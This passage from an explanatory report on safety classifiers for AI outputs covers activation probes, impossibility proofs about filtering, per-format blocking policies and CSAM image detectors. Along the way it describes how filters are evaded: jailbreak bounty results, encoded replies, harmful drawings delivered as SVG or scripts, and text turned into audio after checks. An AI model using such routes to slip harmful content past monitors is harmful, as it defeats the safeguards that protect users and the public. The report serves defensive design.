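The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* runs a probe on every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores helps because the two make different mistakes. On the saved attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, and used less compute.

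The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. It uses almost no compute itself, so the earlier formula gives about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the first cascade, which is the eightfold saving the team reports. The saving over the single exchange classifier is about fortyfold, partly because of newer models and better software. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports added compute of roughly 1% of that used to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the original system added 23.7%.

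For a month from 1 December 2025, the team ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a classifier would have done. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000.

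Anthropic compares this rate with the 0.38% of its original system. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% when the team rebuilt it. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The new design's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. This is the best result of the four systems, but it is based on a single vulnerability, and the team had changed half of the questions and the reward scheme since the first tests. Testers in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak in the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools, so outside experts could still find one in this system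 too.

### Probes at other companies

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. The study, which tested probes only on requests, reached much the same conclusion as Anthropic's, that pairing a probe with a language model that makes its own classification gives the best accuracy with little compute.

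OpenAI added "activation classifiers" to two of its language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. They focus on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI's *Research and releases* page lists a later piece, "Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment", on how the company trains and deploys these monitors to interrupt forbidden behaviour in real time. Three leading developers now use this method, which is decent evidence that it is practical, but little evidence of how it performs on a web page or a drawing.

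Anthropic's production probe reads raw activations, and better probes may be possible. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends "prompted probing", which combines a probe with a written question about the text, when a company can spare the computation. This method needed less training data and worked well on unfamiliar material. For cases where computation is scarce, the study found that probes did better on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

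### What a probe cannot see

Unlike the other designs, a probe trained on prose might catch a harmful drawing without anyone rendering it. To write an SVG of the gardener poisoning the soup, a language model has to work out where the bottle goes and which way it tips, so its activations might represent the poisoning even though its output is only coordinates. This is a testable guess, but the published tests covered written exchanges, and the earlier study of encoded requests found only weak evidence that a guard's activations carried meaning that was not reflected in its verdict.

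A probe also reads only the model it is attached to, so it misses anything that happens elsewhere:

- **A separate image generator.** Many assistants write a description and send it to another model, which draws the picture. The probe covers the description. If the generator adds something the description didn't mention, the probe has no access to it. A company could train a second probe on the generator, but the scoring method for streams of tokens would not carry over directly to a diffusion model.
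- **Files that other software changes.** The assistant may write a script that downloads a photograph, or fill in a template whose other pages it never processed. The finished file then contains material that never passed through the model.
- **Behaviour after delivery.** The green circle turns red only when the user taps it. The model wrote that instruction, so a probe has a chance of catching it, but a picture that the file fetches from another website can change long after the model has finished.

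A probe also needs access to the model's activations. A company that uses a model through an API normally gets only the output, so it has to rely on whatever probes the provider runs. Each new model also needs a newly trained probe, because the weights in w fit only one model's activations. For these reasons, a probe can't replace a check on the finished artifact.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

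Several proofs show that no output classifier can be perfect. Their assumptions don't imply that classifiers are pointless, though people sometimes read the proofs that way.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can predict, for every calculation, whether it will finish. Suppose the assistant writes a script that prints the murderer's name only if a long calculation finishes. To judge every such script correctly, a checker would have to make that prediction for any calculation, so no checker can always answer and always be right. A checker can still answer "not sure" in some cases, and a company that fails closed can withhold those scripts, though it will also withhold some harmless ones.

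Their next argument assumes that the model can write its reply in any reversible code the user can undo, and that the filter sees only the coded reply. The same string could then stand for a spoiler under one code and a soup recipe under another, so the string alone doesn't determine whether the reply is harmful. The numbered suspects are a small example of this. An exchange classifier weakens the second assumption because it also receives the conversation in which the user set up the code, but a small classifier may not be able to follow a code that a large model can.

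They also show that harmless pieces can add up to something harmful, which defeats any filter that checks each piece separately. OpenAI partly addresses this with automated systems that look for patterns across conversations.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and colleagues (2025) prove that some language models have hostile prompts that are easy to write but that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard, as most online security does. They also identify a setting in which filtering outputs is intractable. This resembles the proof by Fairoze and colleagues about filters that are much faster than the model they protect.

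This proof rules out a low-compute external filter that is guaranteed to work for every model and against every attacker. It doesn't show how common such prompts are, or how many real attackers would use them. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone can't ensure safety, which is an argument for methods that use the model's internals. A probe uses them, so the proof doesn't apply to it in the same way. This isn't evidence that probes work, because an attack might still produce activations that a simple weighted sum fails to separate from harmless ones.

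A filter can be useful without a guarantee. Many harmful artifacts are not disguised, as when someone asks for something forbidden in plain words or the model makes a mistake. Hiding harmful content also often lowers its quality. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer the hardest set of GPQA science questions under two of the disguises that attackers had used. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other, so an attacker who gets past the filter that way may receive wrong instructions. But because the drop differed between the two disguises, someone may find a third that barely reduces accuracy.

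## Separate rules and detectors for each format

Converters and probes both leave some artifacts unchecked, so a company that uses them still has to decide how to handle those artifacts. It can list every format its product can deliver and give each one an owner, a detector, a threshold and a rule for files the detector can't check.

### A policy for five formats

Suppose the book-club assistant can return text, PNG pictures, SVG drawings, Python scripts and ZIP archives. The publisher's policy might look like this, with invented thresholds:

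| Format | Owner | Detector | Block when | If the check doesn't run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Chat team | Text classifier, given the request and the reply | Score above 0.80 | Retry once, then withhold |
| PNG | Picture team | Picture classifier, plus text classifier on any words | Picture score above 0.60 or text score above 0.80 | Withhold |
| SVG | Picture team | Convert to PNG and use the PNG row | As for PNG | Withhold |
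| Python | Tools team | Code scanner, plus text classifier on comments and stored text | Any dangerous operation, or text score above 0.80 | Show the code with a warning, but don't run it |
| ZIP | Downloads team | Unpack, then use the other rows for each file | Any file flagged | Remove the unchecked file and tell the reader |
| Anything else | Head of safety | None | – | Withhold |

The owner gets the alert when checks in that row start failing and has to approve any change to the row. PNG and SVG share an owner here because the SVG check depends on the picture classifier, so a change to one could break the other.

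The thresholds differ because classifiers don't share a scale, so a score of 0.60 from one may mean the same as 0.80 from another. The publisher could run a few thousand harmless files of each format through that format's detector and choose the lowest threshold that wrongly flags no more than, say, 1% of them. It would have to repeat this now and then because detectors change. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading the model behind its general moderation endpoint and warns developers that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating.

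A single format can also have several thresholds. In a letter posted on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI described much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content in Sora videos whose subject appeared to be under 18.

Neither check in the Python row would catch the script that draws the gardener poisoning the soup. The publisher could run each script in an isolated environment and apply the PNG row's checks to whatever it draws. If that is too much work, the publisher should at least document the gap so that nobody later assumes the Python row provides full coverage.

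The last row covers every format that nobody thought to list. In code it is one word, the default:

```python
rule = POLICY.get(kind, WITHHOLD)
```

If a programmer writes `RELEASE` there instead, every forgotten format goes out unchecked.

### Four ways to handle an unchecked file

Failing closed is the easiest rule to get right, but it is most disruptive during an outage. If the picture classifier stops working for an hour, readers get no pictures for that hour, and somebody will probably suggest switching the rule off.

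Converting the file to a safer format, as in the SVG row, doesn't help when the converter itself fails or when the reader needs the original.

The publisher could also delay the file until a person has looked at it. This suits rare formats that people already expect to wait for. Reviewing 2,000 files a day at 30 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours of work. Reviewers can notice things that no detector covers, but they have to look at readers' private files.

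Releasing the file with a warning makes sense only if the reader is the person who might get hurt. "Nobody has checked this script" helps someone who doesn't want a malicious script, but it doesn't stop someone who asked for a forbidden drawing from getting it. When OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT in November 2026 for people seeking child abuse material, it combined them with blocks. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT explains the consequences and points the person to help, and OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours.

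### What blocking costs

Let p be the chance that an unchecked file is harmful, H the cost of releasing a harmful file, and B the value of a harmless one to the reader. Releasing the file costs p·H on average, and withholding it costs (1 − p)·B. The publisher should therefore block when

p·H > (1 − p)·B

which is the same as

p > B / (B + H)

Suppose the publisher values a harmless SVG drawing at 1 point and a harmful one at −500. Releasing a drawing and withholding it are then equally good when the chance that it is harmful is 1/501, or about 0.2%. If one drawing in 1,000 is harmful, releasing 1,000 of them does 500 points of harm and withholding them gives up 999 points of value, so the publisher should release them. If five in 1,000 are harmful, releasing them does 2,500 points of harm and withholding them gives up 995 points of value, so the publisher should withhold them.

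A small error in p can therefore reverse the decision. Releasing the drawings when the true rate is 0.5% loses the publisher 1,505 more points per 1,000 files than blocking them would, while blocking them when the true rate is 0.1% loses only 499 more than releasing them would. A publisher that thinks the two rates equally likely should use their average, 0.3%, and block.

The same arithmetic works for the other two options, given some more invented numbers. Say that converting and checking a drawing catches 80% of the harmful ones, wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones and costs readers a fifth of the value of the rest. Human review costs 0.6 points a file, including the wait, catches 95% of the harmful drawings and makes no false blocks. A warning prevents a tenth of the harm. The cost in points per 1,000 files, with the lowest in each column in bold, is then:

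| Rule | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with a warning | **45** | 450 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Convert and check | 250 | **340** | 1,238 | 3,233 |
| Human review | 603 | 625 | **850** | 1,350 |
| Withhold | 1,000 | 999 | 990 | **970** |

Other assumptions would move the crossover points, but across the table the cost of a warning rises 300-fold while the cost of withholding hardly changes, so a publisher that doesn't know p can still predict what withholding will cost.

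These are the files for which p is hardest to estimate. The classifier flags nothing in a blind cell, so its flags make p seem to be zero. The publisher could check a random sample by hand, but if it found nothing harmful in 300 drawings, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, well above the break-even point. It would need to find nothing harmful in about 1,500 drawings to be reasonably confident that p is under 0.2%.

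Even a good estimate can go out of date, because p will rise once people who want a forbidden drawing learn to ask for SVG.

For some kinds of harm, nobody should do this calculation. Child abuse images are illegal to possess in most countries, so no value of B would justify releasing an unchecked format in which the product is likely to produce them.

### Accuracy, false alarms and speed

The publisher also has to choose how strict each detector should be and how long it can take. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that a guard can't let less harm through without losing useful content, rejecting harmless requests or taking longer. They compared commercial filters, small open classifiers and general language models given moderation instructions. The paper describes guards as filters on a model's output, but its test sets consist of prompts, so the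 results are better evidence about input checks.

The paper reports F1 scores, which are hard to interpret here because each of the two test sets used below seems to contain only one kind of item. If every item is harmful and the guard catches a share a of them, the score works out as 2a / (1 + a). The same formula applies to harmless items and the share that the guard lets through. Working backwards from the scores gives these approximate figures:

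| Guard | Harmful requests caught (SAGE) | Harmless look-alikes blocked (PHTest) | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | under 1% | 0% | 0.07 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 72% | 19% | 0.3 |
| Enkrypt AI's guard | 82% | 15% | 0.05 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 86% | 12% | 0.2 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 96% | 13% | 0.7–1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple instructions | 86% | 7% | 0.4–0.6 |
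| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 97% | 30% | 1.8–1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 97% | 25% | 7.9–8.6 |

The two Gemini rows show the trade-off most clearly because they use the same model. When asked to reason step by step, it caught another 11% of the harmful requests, but it blocked four times as many harmless ones and took at least three times as long. Azure is the extreme case, blocking no harmless requests on this test but catching almost no harmful ones, perhaps partly because it looks for only four kinds of harm.

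But the trade-off, though real for a company adjusting one detector, is much weaker for a company choosing between detectors. In the table, Enkrypt AI's guard beats OpenAI's endpoint in all three columns, so a company could switch to it without giving up anything on those measures, at least on these two test sets. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which is a reason to want an independent test. Bedrock also caught more than OpenAI's endpoint, with fewer false alarms and less delay.

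Bedrock looks well balanced in the table, but it scored only 0.112 on Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a public collection of harmless prompts. That score implies that it blocked about 94% of them. Many of the prompts tell a chatbot to play a role, so Bedrock may have mistaken them for attempts to manipulate the model. A customer checking only outputs would have less need for the filter that detects such attempts.

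These models are old and the exact figures will have changed, but the differences in speed are still a good argument for separate rules. Eight seconds is too long to wait for each line of a chat, but someone downloading a ZIP archive might not notice it. If 1% of artifacts go to a detector that takes 8.6 seconds, it adds less than a tenth of a second to the average delay. With separate rules, the publisher can use a fast detector for text and a slow, careful one for the rarer formats.

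### Rules that differ on purpose

The publisher might want different rules for the same content in different formats. It could let the assistant reveal an ending in text to a reader who has finished the book, but never in a picture, because people share pictures without the conversation around them.

From outside, a rule that allows content in one format but not another looks the same as a coverage gap. But with a rule, somebody decided on the difference and wrote down why. The logs should also separate the two cases, with "allowed under the finished-book rule" for the rule and "not checked" for the gap. If the team finds the difference in its test results first and thinks of a reason afterwards, it was a gap.

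OpenAI planned a rule of this kind for ChatGPT's "adult mode", which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025. Parameter reports that the mode would have let adults who passed an age check have sexually explicit text conversations, but kept the restrictions on explicit images, audio and video. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, before anyone could see how well it worked. Staff, advisers and investors had objected to it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

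The reported reasons mostly explain why OpenAI gave up on the text. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The investors' worries apply more to pictures. TechSpot connects them to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whose users had flooded the social network X with images that undressed people, including some minors. Some regions banned Grok. An explicit story can also harm a real person, but a convincing picture of that person is probably worse and easier to share. OpenAI's reason for speech, given earlier with GPT-4o, was that hearing erotic content may affect people more than reading it.

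A critic interviewed by Fortune (2025) expected adult content to spread from text to voice and pictures anyway, since ChatGPT has all three. If an app has a button that reads replies aloud, a user can turn permitted text into forbidden audio after the text check has passed it. The company has to apply the audio rule when it generates the audio, and it needs a detector for that stricter format to enforce the rule.

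### A classifier for child abuse images

OpenAI's general moderation endpoint checks only text for sexual content involving minors. This limit is at least partly deliberate, because OpenAI tells developers never to send suspected child abuse images there. A separate classifier for such images came out on 16 November 2026, and approved organisations can use it for free.

Before this, OpenAI had described two ways of checking uploads. It compared them with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, a method called hash matching, and it ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find new ones. Hash matching is of little use for checking an image generator's output because, as ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) points out, newly created material can't match any existing fingerprint. OpenAI's new classifier estimates how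 likely an image is to be abusive, even if it is new, and gives a separate signal for whether AI may have made it.

OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, the first for any detector of this kind. The results come from several different tests:

| Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, on images that users uploaded | An estimated 48% fewer flags than its existing tool, for about the same number of abusive images found |
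| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban |
| SafetyKit | It detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children |

OpenAI also estimates that a flagged image is about twice as likely to contain abuse as before, which follows from the drop in flags. If the number of flags falls from 100 to 52 and the number of real cases among them stays the same, the share of flags that are correct rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

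The partners' figures aren't comparable because the 72% is a share of flags, the 90% is a share of harmful cases, and the ban rate depends partly on invideo AI's own rules. SafetyKit's result is the most useful for this subject, since an AI system could easily produce a drawing. OpenAI's comparison used uploads, so it doesn't show how much the classifier would reduce false alarms on generated pictures.

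The model card also reports results by race, which show an alarming gap. The main signal caught only about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. An overall figure would have hidden this gap, just as an average over formats can hide a format the classifier misses. A company that lowered the threshold for all PNG files to close the racial gap would also add false alarms for everyone. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause, but they also credit it for publishing the figures. Other developers don't publish theirs, so nobody outside can tell whether their classifiers are any better.

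ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety tools, highlights three more limitations from the card. The classifier does worse on images of the youngest children. OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. Its precision on real traffic may also be very different from its precision on the test set.

The last of these follows from how rare the material is. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. On a test set that is half abusive, more than 99% of its flags will be correct. On a service where one image in 10,000 is abusive, only about 8% will be correct, because there are 9,999 harmless images for every abusive one. A company that uses the test result to decide how many reviewers it needs will have far too few.

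The new classifier also accepts an image only as a separate request, and developers can't use it with the option that returns moderation scores along with a generated reply. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, a similar classifier, accepts MP4 and MOV files as well as JPEG and PNG, so a company that makes videos could consider it. Hive converts each file to a list of numbers, deletes the original and classifies the numbers, so it never stores the material.

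The book-club publisher would have to do more than add either detector to its table. To get access to OpenAI's, an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house that helped to build the classifier. ROOST's free software, Coop, provides both, but the publisher would still need trained people to review the images, so this row of the table most needs someone responsible for it.

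An assistant that designs biological sequences also needs a detector built for them, such as the kind of screening software that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. A protein or DNA sequence is written as a string of letters, so a text classifier will accept it as input, but a classifier trained on prose cannot tell whether the sequence is dangerous.

### Keeping up with new formats

One objection to separate rules for each format is that they will always be late. For example, a company could add animated GIFs in November, and its safety team could find out in December that its image check covers only one frame.

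The default in the policy table removes much of this problem. If the delivery software withholds any format that has no row, a late rule delays the launch instead of letting unchecked files go out. This gives the product team a reason to ask for the rule early. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* similarly advises developers to think about misuse as early as possible so they don't have to retrofit safeguards into a complicated product.

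Before a new format gets its row, the publisher could require the team to do the following:

1. Send a blank file and a file with the planted test sentence through the real delivery route.
2. Run ten or more harmful items and some harmless ones in the new format, and compare the results with the same items in an old format.
3. Break the detector on purpose and confirm that the rule for unchecked files takes effect.
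4. Name the owner and record the threshold, the date and the version of the detector.

None of this takes long except the second step, which needs someone to make the test files.

If the team has no trained detector for the new format yet, it could start with a model that reasons about whether an item breaks a written policy, because the team can change the policy just by editing it. OpenAI uses an internal model of this kind, and according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, this lets the company update its rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies and spends more computation on applying them carefully.

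The team should probably replace this with a specialised detector later. In its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of that model. It can also be slow and expensive to run. A new format won't have that many labelled examples at first, but it may after a year.

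Large companies already review each launch in some way. For example, OpenAI built the safeguards for Images 2.5 on those for Images 2.0 and added more for new risks, and its *Deployment safety* index lists a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1. But a review of a product could still miss one of the formats it delivers.

A new format is harder to handle when it is embedded in an old one. When a chat app starts drawing Mermaid diagrams, the model's reply is still text, so the delivery software detects no new file type to withhold. Lobe Chat had this problem after it fixed its SVG flaw. The publisher should therefore repeat the launch check whenever its app starts to display or run something in a new way, even if the list of formats stays the same. The publisher doesn't control the reader's other programs and won't know if, for example, a text editor adds support for diagrams.
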